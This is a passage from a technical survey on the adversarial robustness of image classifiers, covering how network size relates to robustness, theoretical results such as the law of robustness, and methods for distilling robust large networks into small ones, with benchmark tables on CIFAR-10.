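A smaller network can still be more robust than a larger one when the comparison fixes training compute instead of data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training images, so a network with a third of the parameters can train on three times as many images with the same compute. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters this way, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous record for the same training method was 70.69%, from a network with 267 million parameters and about the same training compute. The smaller network did better because the larger one had seen too few images. The larger network might still be more robust if both trained on the same number of images.

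Their fitted formula suggests that a network half the most efficient size would be equally robust if it were trained on more data, which would take only about 10% more training compute. The smaller network would then take less compute to run.

In 2024, a network with 94 layers and more than 316 million parameters set a RobustBench record for CIFAR-10 at the customary L∞ limit of 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It was the largest and most robust network in its study, and was trained on 500 million samples. The ranking's best result had already risen from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71% in 2023. Size alone can't explain this rise, because the later networks also had better training methods and far more data than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

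Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however large the network and its training set become. To find out why, they examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4, which can process images, tried to classify them. By the researchers' criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed their original class, and some clearly showed a different one. Assuming the human classifiers would have correctly labelled every image that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%.

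The study had few participants, all from the research team, but its results offer a plausible reason for the predicted limit. Some permitted changes alter what the picture shows, so keeping the original answer no longer indicates robustness. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The researchers estimate that closing the remaining gap to human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

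## 2018–2026: what theory says about size and robustness

Since 2018, researchers have proved in some settings that a robust model must be large, and in others that extra parameters make a model less robust. Unlike experiments, which can only compare trained networks, a theorem can cover every network of a given size, including those that no training method has found.

### The Lipschitz constant

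Many of these theorems measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A change of size r can therefore move the output by at most L × r. Suppose a two-class model answers according to the sign of f, and f(x) = 1 for some image. An attacker has to lower the output by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes, which takes a change of at least 1/L. If L = 2, no change smaller than 0.5 can succeed. If L = 20, the guarantee extends only to 0.05.

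A small Lipschitz constant L guarantees some robustness, but a large one doesn't prove that a model is easy to fool. L depends on the steepest part of the function f, which may be far from any real image. L also depends on the scale of f, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Theorems about L therefore need to fix that scale, for example by requiring the output to match labels between −1 and 1.

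### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. If a model with p parameters closely fits n training examples in d dimensions, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The parameters have a limited size, and the output changes gradually as they change.
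- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The inputs here have a length of about 1.
- The labels contain noise that nobody could predict from the input.
- The model's squared error on the training data is lower than the variance of this noise, so it must have fitted some of the noise.

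The argument is easiest to follow when each label is a coin flip, +1 or −1, and the model fits every label exactly:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. By isoperimetry, it can't equal +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. One of the two values must have a probability below about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n labels require the rarer value, so the function fits all the data with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).
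3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions.
4. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is close to zero unless L² is at least about nd/p.

A larger model can represent more functions, so they are more likely to include a smooth one that fits the noise.

For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, the formula gives these values:

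| Parameters | Smallest possible L | Largest change that L can rule out (1/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 1 million | 12 | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 154 million | 1 | 1 |

The table shows how the bound scales but doesn't predict how real networks behave. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which make the bound more than 500 times smaller. The table's value of 12 for a million parameters then drops below 0.03, which is too low to restrict anything in practice.

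The number of parameters needed also depends on how large a change the model has to resist. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) points out that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, changes much larger than 1/√d can defeat a model of any size. A model that only has to resist smaller changes can have an L of around √d, which is 55 here. The law then requires a number of parameters proportional to n (the top row of the table) rather than nd.

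For L close to 1, the figure of nd is nearly exact. Bubeck and Sellke construct a suitable function by placing a smooth bump at each training input, whose height equals that input's label. In high dimensions, random inputs are usually far enough apart that the bumps don't overlap. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

The law makes size necessary for a smooth fit, but not sufficient. A network with a billion parameters can still have an enormous Lipschitz constant, and ordinary training may never produce anything like the bump function. Peter reports an example from *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023). Random-features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, were not robust at any size by that paper's measure. Some neural tangent kernel models, which approximate very wide networks whose weights barely move during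 training, did reach the bound once p was about nd.

Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with the MNIST experiment in which Mądry and colleagues varied a network's capacity. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of 15 to 150. With 60,000 images, this puts nd, the number of parameters the law calls for, at roughly 1 to 10 million. In the experiment, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. A similar estimate for ImageNet suggests that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as the robust networks of the time had. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative", partly because the experiment measured accuracy on attacked test images, while the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant.

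### Later versions of the law

The factor d in the law comes from assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and allows any inputs within a bounded region, which weakens the bound to about √(n/p). It also proves a bound of about n^(1/d) for any number of parameters, but this adds almost nothing in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, it is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004.

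Peter studied an intermediate case, in which smooth functions may stray from their average more often than isoperimetry allows. The original bound holds as long as p isn't much larger than n. Beyond that, it weakens to about n√d/p, and Peter showed that this weakening does occur for some inputs. The weaker bound reaches 1 at n√d parameters, which for the CIFAR-10 figures is about 2.8 million, compared with 154 million for the original bound.

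Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on parameter size for two-layer ReLU networks, though the resulting bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU unit creases the function along a flat surface, and creases on different surfaces can't cancel. A smooth function can therefore have only gentle creases, however large the network's weights are. The bound depends on the number of distinct creases, so adding redundant units doesn't relax it. The limit on parameter size can't be dropped for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law.

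*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers and replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores. Suppose a classifier has p ≥ n parameters, each stored with limited precision, and makes fewer training errors than any model of its kind could achieve on new data. Under isoperimetry and some technical conditions, its average distance is then at most about √(p/nd), or a multiple of 1/√d if that is larger. This bound is more informative than a large Lipschitz constant because it concerns typical inputs, not just the steepest part of the function. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance increased with the width of the network.

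A model that fits the training data smoothly can still be less robust on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the difference. For example, suppose the label noise has a variance of 0.25, and a model with L = 1 fits the noisy labels perfectly. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can raise the squared error on the training data to at most 0.01. On new data, the error is at least 0.25 even without an attack, because no model can predict the noise.

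### Tasks in which robustness needs a larger model

The law concerns models that fit noise, but robustness can require a larger model even when the labels contain no noise. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which each input consists of a random string of bits and one extra number. The label is a very hard function of the bits. The extra number is a small value ε when the label is 1 and zero when the label is 0, so it reveals the label.

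A simple classifier can always be right by reading only the extra number. But an attacker who can change each value by ε can erase the information in that number. Rounding to 0 or 1 still recovers the bits, so a robust classifier exists. However, it has to compute the hard function from the bits, which can take exponentially longer than reading one number.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for data that a flat boundary separates perfectly. The data points start in a grid on a flat sheet with d − 1 dimensions, and each is then moved very slightly above or below the sheet. Points above belong to one class and points below to the other. Each point's side is chosen arbitrarily, but an ordinary classifier only needs to check which side a point is on.

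An attacker can remove this information by pushing any point back onto the sheet. A robust classifier therefore has to identify each point by its position in the grid and store its class. With ten points along each side and 784 dimensions, the grid has 10^783 points. The number of arbitrary labels that a ReLU network can store grows only polynomially with its parameter count, so the network must be exponentially large in d, even if it may misclassify a small share of the points.

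Fitting a finite training set robustly is much easier. Li and colleagues show that about Nd parameters are enough for N well-separated examples, ignoring logarithms. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) finds that when the attacker's limit is small compared with the distance between classes, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, for which about √N are enough, but the number rises as the limit grows. A network that can resist every attack on its training images may therefore still be far too small to resist attacks on new ones.

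The grid is a worst case, and real images are probably more regular. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a curved surface with k dimensions, the required size is roughly exponential in k instead of d. They cite evidence that k is about 10 for MNIST.

Limits on computing power can also increase the number of parameters needed. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) constructs tasks based on a long string that a pseudorandom generator produces from a short seed. A learner with unlimited computing power could work out the seed and store only that, but a realistic learner can't tell the string from a random one, so it has to store all of it. To learn robustly, it also has to store a second, longer string.

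In one example, the unlimited learner needs about λ parameters, where λ is the length of the seed. A realistic learner needs about λ⁵ for ordinary accuracy and λ¹⁰ for robustness. Like most of cryptography, the result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Garg and colleagues also describe a task in which a fixed number of parameters is enough to resist any attacker with realistic computing power, but resisting an unlimited attacker takes far more. They stress that these results don't show that real-world problems behave the same way.

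### Settings in which extra parameters hurt

Hassani and Javanmard found the opposite effect of size in random-features models after adversarial training. Their data follow a linear rule, y = ⟨x, β⟩ + noise. They derived an exact formula for the error when the numbers of examples, dimensions and parameters grow in proportion. The error from gradient descent on 300 examples in 100 dimensions closely matched the formula.

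Without an attacker, the error was lowest for an infinitely large model, but under attack the best model often had a finite size, in some settings with fewer parameters than training examples. Against the strongest attacks, adversarial training did worse at every model size than always predicting zero. These attacks are severe, though, because the vector β has length 1, so a change of size 1 along it shifts ⟨x, β⟩ by as much as it typically varies between inputs.

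Linear models can show the same effect. According to Hassani and Javanmard, *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) proves that linear regression and classification can be more robust if the model doesn't fit the training data perfectly. But a linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of dimension.

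Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that the close fit can itself be harmful, whatever the model's size or training method. Suppose a model matches every training label to within δ. Compared with the best possible method, its worst-case error under attack then includes an extra term of about

$$\mathbb{E}\,\max_{i}\,\big(|\xi_i| - \delta\big)_+^2,$$

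where ξ_i is the noise in label i, the subscript + replaces negative values with zero, and the maximum covers all training points within the attacker's reach. The attacker moves a new input onto a nearby training point with a very noisy label, and the model repeats that label's error.

More training data can make this worse, because it puts more noisy points within an attacker's reach. Peng and Yang call this a curse of sample size. The effect may be weak for photographs, since an attacker limited to invisible changes can rarely turn a new photograph into one from the training set.

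Whether larger models appear less robust can also depend on which attacks are counted. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) separates attacks that leave the true class unchanged from those that alter it. As the ratio of parameters to examples grew, the overall error under attack rose, but the error from attacks that preserved the true class fell. A two-layer ReLU network showed the same pattern. Adversarial examples are usually defined as keeping their true class, and by that definition the larger models were more robust.

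### Input dimension before training

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, attribute vulnerability to the number of inputs. They start from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which the effect of an attack grows in proportion to d if the average weight stays the same. But designers normally give a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights, with a typical size of about 1/√d. An attacker who shifts each of the d inputs by ε can then move the output by about

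$$d \times \varepsilon \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that vulnerability also grows as √d, where d is the number of input values, in deep ReLU networks with standard random starting weights, almost regardless of their architecture. A wider layer creates more paths from input to output but has smaller weights, and the two effects cancel, so the number of parameters does not affect how vulnerability scales. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, √d is 388, about seven times the figure for a CIFAR-10 image.

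The proof covers only untrained networks and small changes, so the researchers also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Vulnerability still grew with √d after ordinary training. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it.

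Lower resolution isn't necessarily safer, though. On a 12-class set of real photographs, adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better with the original images than with shrunken ones. Shrinking a real photograph discards information, whereas the enlarged CIFAR-10 images contained no new information.

### Why the results are compatible

The theorems make different demands on the model:

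| Result | What the model has to do | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Fit noisy training labels | Makes a smoother fit possible |
| Li and colleagues | Classify new inputs correctly under attack, in a worst-case task | Makes a robust classifier possible |
| Hassani and Javanmard | Learn a linear rule by adversarial training, with a random first layer | Often increases the error under attack |
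| Peng and Yang | Fit noisy training labels, by any method | Not part of the theorem |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Nothing yet, because its weights are random | None |

The law of robustness doesn't apply to a model that doesn't fit the noise. For example, a function that always gives the same output has a Lipschitz constant of zero and needs only one parameter. Hassani and Javanmard similarly note that small models may fit the training data imperfectly and still be smooth. In their setting the true rule is linear, so a robust model needs little extra capacity. In the grid task, however, the robust classifier is too complicated for a small model to represent.

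Peng and Yang's result is also consistent with the law. Among models that fit the noise, a large one can be smoother than a small one, yet both can be less robust than a model that does not fit the noise.

Distilling a large network into a small one doesn't get round the law, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. The bound applies to every function that the small network can represent, however training found it. They also cover the case where the large network helps to decide which connections the small one keeps. If s of the original p parameters remain, the bound becomes about

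$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{s \log p}}.$$

The bound depends on the size of the original network only through a logarithm, so starting from a billion parameters instead of a million weakens it by a factor of at most about 1.2.

But the law applies to a distilled student only if it fits the noise in the original labels, and training on a teacher's soft labels may prevent that. Stopping training early can also keep a network from fitting the noise, without making the network smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks became more vulnerable late in training, while their accuracy on clean test images was still improving, and that stopping earlier reduced the damage from attacks.

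## 2019–2026: distilling robust large models into small ones

Adversarial training works better with large networks, but phones and cars often can't run them. From 2019, researchers therefore began using distillation to try to pass a large network's robustness on to a small one. This approach assumes that the large network is more robust, contrary to the claim that larger models are easier to attack.

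In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) first distilled a teacher that wasn't robust, which also tests whether distilling a large model into a small one makes it safer. The teacher was ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They distilled it at T = 30 into MobileNetV2, a network for mobile devices with 2.3 million parameters. Under 20 steps of PGD with the customary limit of 8/255, both networks had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Shrinking the network gave no useful protection, although two scores of zero can't rule out a small difference in the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

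### Adversarially robust distillation

The method that Goldblum and colleagues proposed, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), starts from a teacher that has already been through adversarial training. The student then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha T^2\, D\big(q_T(x+\delta),\, p_T(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, J(\theta, x, y)\Big].$$

Here q_T and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature T, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and J is the student's ordinary loss on the clean image. The change δ is the one within the limit that most raises the student's loss on the correct class. Training works as in adversarial training, with ten steps of PGD against the current student for each batch, except that the student's output on each altered image has to match the teacher's output on the clean original. The teacher's outputs can be computed once and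 stored.

The weight α is usually 1, which removes the hard-label term. The teacher receives no adversarial examples during distillation. Goldblum and colleagues tried using the teacher's output on the adversarial example as the target, but this lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

Defensive distillation, by contrast, used a non-robust first network, a second network of the same size, and only clean images. An ARD student also trains at a high temperature and then runs at T = 1, which looks suspicious. But the logits in defensive distillation grew because the first network had to fit hard labels at the high temperature. An ARD teacher trains at the ordinary temperature, so a student that copies it should have logits of ordinary size and a softmax that doesn't saturate.

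### How much the teacher adds

Goldblum and colleagues' experiments with different teachers help to separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the effect of the soft labels. In each row below, MobileNetV2 trains on adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 images:

| Source of the labels | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on clean images | 44.61% |
| Hard labels (ordinary adversarial training) | 46.90% |
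| ResNet-18 after adversarial training | 50.22% |
| 34-layer wide network after TRADES training | 50.42% |

A student distilled from a teacher with no robustness was still fairly robust, so most of the robustness comes from training on adversarial examples. A robust teacher added about 3.5 percentage points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, it raised robust accuracy from 22.80% to 27.64%.

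The teacher's size and robustness mattered little. The wide network has 46.2 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 56.61%, while the ResNet-18 teacher reached only 44.46%, less than MobileNetV2 achieved by adversarial training alone. Yet their students were almost equally robust. Distilling the adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 also raised robust accuracy, from 44.46% to 51.21%, so the benefit can't come only from a large teacher's greater robustness. Robust soft labels seem to improve adversarial training even when the teacher is no more robust than the student would have been without them.

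ARD took 41 hours on one graphics processor, the same as adversarial training. A faster version, which updates the adversarial example and the network's parameters from the same backward pass, took about 5 hours, but the student's robust accuracy fell to 37%.

### When clean images are enough

Ordinary distillation on clean images also takes about 5 hours, and sometimes it passes on most of a robust teacher's robustness. Goldblum and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the teacher. These are the results for MobileNetV2 students that saw no adversarial examples:

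| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 44.46% | 38.21% | 76.86% |
| Wide network, PGD training | 45.75% | 5.46% | 92.49% |
| Wide network, TRADES training | 56.61% | 21.69% | 85.6% |
| Wide network, PGD training, CIFAR-100 | 28.36% | 1.30% | 25.54% |

In the second row, the student's clean accuracy of 92.49% is well above its teacher's 84.41% and close to what ordinary training achieves. This suggests that the cause was the teacher's high confidence about its training images, which made its soft labels nearly hard labels, so the student learned from them as an ordinary network would.

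Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Teachers trained for up to about 100 passes through the data could pass their robustness to a student through clean images. Teachers trained for longer stayed robust but could no longer pass their robustness on. By then, the gap between their highest and second-highest logits had grown on the training images, which are the only images the student trains on.

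Mixing in hard labels also makes the student less robust. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the hard-label term a weight of 1%, the robust accuracy of a student distilled from a ResNet-18 teacher fell from 38.21% to 28.36%. At 5%, it fell to 9.65%. Temperature had little effect, whereas the apparent protection from defensive distillation had depended almost entirely on it. The student's robust accuracy was 35.44% at T = 1 and between 38% and 39% at every setting from 10 to 100.

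### Small changes to the soft labels

To find out which part of a soft label matters, Seguin and colleagues altered the teacher's logits before distillation. They distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, and measured robust accuracy with two of AutoAttack's four attacks:

| Change to the teacher's logits | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
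| None | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Shuffle all except the highest | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| Shuffle all except the highest, and correct the teacher's mistakes | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Keep the values, but rank the classes as an ordinary network does | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Shuffling the teacher's lower logits removed more than half of the student's robustness, even though it left the teacher's answer and confidence unchanged. Correcting the teacher's mistakes removed the rest. The teacher misclassified about 20% of the training images, and the student evidently learned from these errors which classes a robust network confuses. Preserving the top three logits kept almost 80% of the student's robustness, and preserving the top seven kept about 99%.

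The last row shows that softening labels is not enough. Its labels have the same modest confidence as a robust network's, but they favor the same classes as an ordinary network's. Label smoothing also did poorly in the original tests of defensive distillation.

A student that trains on adversarial examples depends less on the exact labels. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained such a student with three kinds of soft label. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.49% with a robust teacher's labels, 47.88% with smoothed hard labels and 42.87% with an ordinary network's labels, compared with 45.83% for plain adversarial training. Poor soft labels can therefore cancel the benefit of distillation, but the adversarial examples still provide most of the robustness.

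### RSLAD and AdaAD

Zi and colleagues noticed that TRADES already contains a form of distillation, because it trains a network to match its own clean output when under attack. ARD replaces the network's own output with a better teacher's, but still uses hard labels to search for adversarial examples. Their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), removes hard labels altogether. *Adaptive adversarial distillation* (AdaAD), from Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, also involves the teacher in the search. The methods differ as follows:

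| Method | The search looks for a change that maximises | Student's target on the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Loss on the correct class | Hard label |
| ARD | Loss on the correct class | Teacher's output on the clean image |
| RSLAD | Distance from the teacher's output on the clean image | Teacher's output on the clean image |
| AdaAD | Disagreement between student and teacher on the altered image | Teacher's output on the altered image |

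RSLAD also trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, and it keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. Zi and colleagues tested it with the 34-layer, 46.2-million-parameter design as the teacher. This teacher had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.08% on CIFAR-10. The students were ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2:

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
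|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.38% | 45.83% | 82.48% | 46.32% |
| TRADES | 81.93% | 49.23% | 80.57% | 47.17% |
| ARD | 83.93% | 49.19% | 83.20% | 48.34% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 83.40% | 50.17% |

The benefit of distillation depends on the baseline. ARD improved ResNet-18's robustness by 3.4 points over PGD training but not over TRADES, although its clean accuracy was two points higher than that of TRADES. RSLAD was more robust than TRADES by 2.3 points on ResNet-18 and 3.0 on MobileNetV2. Part of RSLAD's gain may come from longer training, since it made 300 passes through the data and ARD normally makes 200. With 300 passes, ARD reached 49.70% robust accuracy. Adding RSLAD's search for adversarial examples raised this to 50.35%, and the full RSLAD method reached 51.49%.

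AdaAD changes the target because a fixed one can be wrong. Suppose a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on a clean image and 0.5 on an altered version that looks less like a cat. RSLAD trains the student to output 0.7 for both images, while AdaAD uses 0.5 as the target for the altered one. AdaAD's search needs gradients from the teacher as well as the student, which adds computation when the teacher is large.

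Huang, Chen and colleagues used a 34-layer teacher twice as wide as Zi's, with a clean accuracy of 86.03% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 57.71%:

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.95% | 47.69% | 77.54% | 44.56% |
| TRADES | 83.00% | 49.21% | 79.80% | 45.67% |
| RSLAD | 83.52% | 48.66% | 81.11% | 46.75% |
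| AdaAD | 85.58% | 51.37% | 83.79% | 47.66% |

RSLAD scored lower here than in its own paper, even though this teacher was more robust. The two groups used different teachers and training schedules, so scores can't be compared directly between the two tables.

AdaAD also lets the student train on much larger image changes than it will face in testing. Raising the training limit from 8/255 to 32/255 reduced the other methods' AutoAttack accuracy to below 40%, while AdaAD's ResNet-18 improved to 54.23%. A change of 32/255 can make an image ambiguous, but a method with a fixed target still trains the student to give the original answer. With a weaker teacher, the AdaAD student reached 52.86%, slightly above the teacher's 51.79%. This doesn't show that being smaller helped, because ResNet-18 had also surpassed a teacher of the same size.

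### Stronger teachers, weaker students

A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. Zi and colleagues distilled six teachers of increasing size into ResNet-18. The student's robustness increased with teacher size up to a 34-layer teacher with 46.2 million parameters, then fell. They called this "robust saturation" and suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to imitate.

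Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, showed that size can't be the whole explanation. They used RSLAD to distil public robust networks into ResNet-18 and measured both teacher and student with AutoAttack:

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Share of transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
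| 94 layers, width 16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
| 70 layers, width 16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| 28 layers, width 10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |
| 34 layers, width 10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |

Of the four teachers, the least robust produced the most robust student. The 94-layer network, which set the RobustBench record in 2024, produced a student less robust than one trained with TRADES and no teacher (46.46%). But the smallest teacher produced the least robust student, and the much larger 70-layer network worked well.

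Lee and Chung attribute the failures to the teachers' overconfidence. The two poor teachers gave very high probability to the right answer even on adversarial examples made against the student, so their soft labels resembled hard ones. Their students suffered from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but eventually falls on new ones. Between the best and last stages of training, these students lost 5.4 and 7.0 points of accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.2 points or less for the students of the two good teachers. To test whether overconfidence was the cause, they gradually mixed the true labels into the 70-layer teacher's outputs. The student then overfitted more, and its behaviour under attack varied more between training sets. Because the teacher stayed the same, this is better evidence than a comparison of different networks.

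The table's last column measures how similarly the student and teacher respond to attacks. An adversarial example made against the student counts as transferable if the teacher's output on it is at least as close to the teacher's output under a direct attack as to its output on the clean image. If the teacher's output hardly changes on the student's adversarial examples, the teacher's labels give the student little information about where mistakes are likely.

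Their remedy gives each training image a weight equal to the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example:

$$w = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With two classes, an output of 0.99 and 0.01 gets a weight of 0.056, while 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.673, about twelve times as much. With this weighting, the 94-layer teacher's ResNet-18 student reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.34%, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier distillation method. The MobileNetV2 student reached 49.88%, compared with 46.50% for TRADES. With a suitable 34-layer teacher, however, the weighting barely improved on the best earlier method (52.69% against 52.55%). Even without the weighting, this teacher produced a more robust student than the 94-layer teacher did with it.

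### Images that a small student can't learn

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, May 2026) proposed a deeper explanation for overfitting. Some training images may be impossible for a small network to classify robustly, and training it to match a teacher's confident, correct answers on those images does harm.

They looked for unlearnable images by training 60 models of each architecture, using six training methods with ten random starts each. An image counted as unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 models, each taken at its most robust stage of training, misclassified it under attack. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the 34-layer wide network. Most of the images that the smaller networks couldn't learn were therefore learnable with more capacity.

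The theory uses a two-class problem and a two-layer student. Each image contains one useful feature and a lot of random noise. In most images the student can detect the useful feature, but in a few the feature is one to which it can't respond. On those images, a student that hasn't memorised anything gives each class a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to its output is the student's probability minus the target:

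- If the teacher is uncertain and also answers 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the image has little influence on training.
- If the teacher answers almost 1, the gradient is about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and training keeps pushing the student towards the right answer. It can get there only by memorising that image's noise.

An attacker can then add the memorised noise pattern to a new image and overwhelm the useful feature. Lee and Chung prove that, under their assumptions, the student of an uncertain teacher has robust error close to zero, while the student of a confident one has robust error of at least about 50%, no better than guessing. Hard labels have the same effect as a confident teacher, so the theory also accounts for overfitting in ordinary adversarial training.

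The proof assumes that the student can never respond to the difficult feature. A real network might partly learn it, so the contrast between zero and 50% shouldn't carry over to photographs. Lee and Chung therefore tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. This made ResNet-18 much less robust on test images when it was trained with PGD or distilled from a confident teacher, but its robustness remained stable when the teacher was uncertain. With the uncertain teacher, its robust accuracy on the training images also stayed below 100%, as one would expect if it was ignoring the images it couldn't learn. The two teachers also differed in architecture and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

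The theory leads to a practical test for choosing a teacher. The defender trains one reference network with PGD, collects the training images that this network misclassifies under attack, and measures each candidate teacher's average entropy on them. Across 19 public CIFAR-10 networks, teachers with higher entropy tended to produce more robust students. A teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy was negatively correlated with its student's.

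Lee and Chung also compared five distillation methods, including ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD, with one teacher of each kind:

| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy (maximum 2.30) | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Students' AutoAttack accuracy, average | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Students' AutoAttack accuracy, range | 38.40–43.91% | 48.66–52.73% |
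| Students' final PGD accuracy, average | 42.46% | 54.97% |
| Loss of PGD accuracy since the best stage, average | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The worst method with the uncertain teacher beat the best method with the confident one. But these results come from the end of training, when overfitting has done the most damage. Adding back the accuracy losses in the last row gives average PGD accuracies at the best point in training of 49.7% with the confident teacher and 55.5% with the uncertain one. Stopping training early would therefore cut the gap between the teachers by about half, from 12.5 points to 5.8.

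### Other recent methods and their evaluation

In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) average the teacher's outputs on the clean and adversarial versions of each image and use the result as the soft label. The student trains only on the adversarial version. They also modify PGD so that its emphasis shifts during the search from correctly classified images to misclassified ones. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 83.56% accuracy on clean images and 47.75% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.33% and 46.63% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 20.85% to 23.44%.

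The DARD paper compares its method with PGD training and ARD, but not with TRADES, RSLAD or AdaAD, all of which scored higher on the same architecture in other groups' experiments. It describes the method as a transfer from a large teacher to a compact student, but doesn't give the size or robustness of the teacher, which it calls ResNet-56. The standard CIFAR network of that name has under a million parameters, fewer than a tenth as many as ResNet-18, so if the paper used that version, the student was larger than the teacher.

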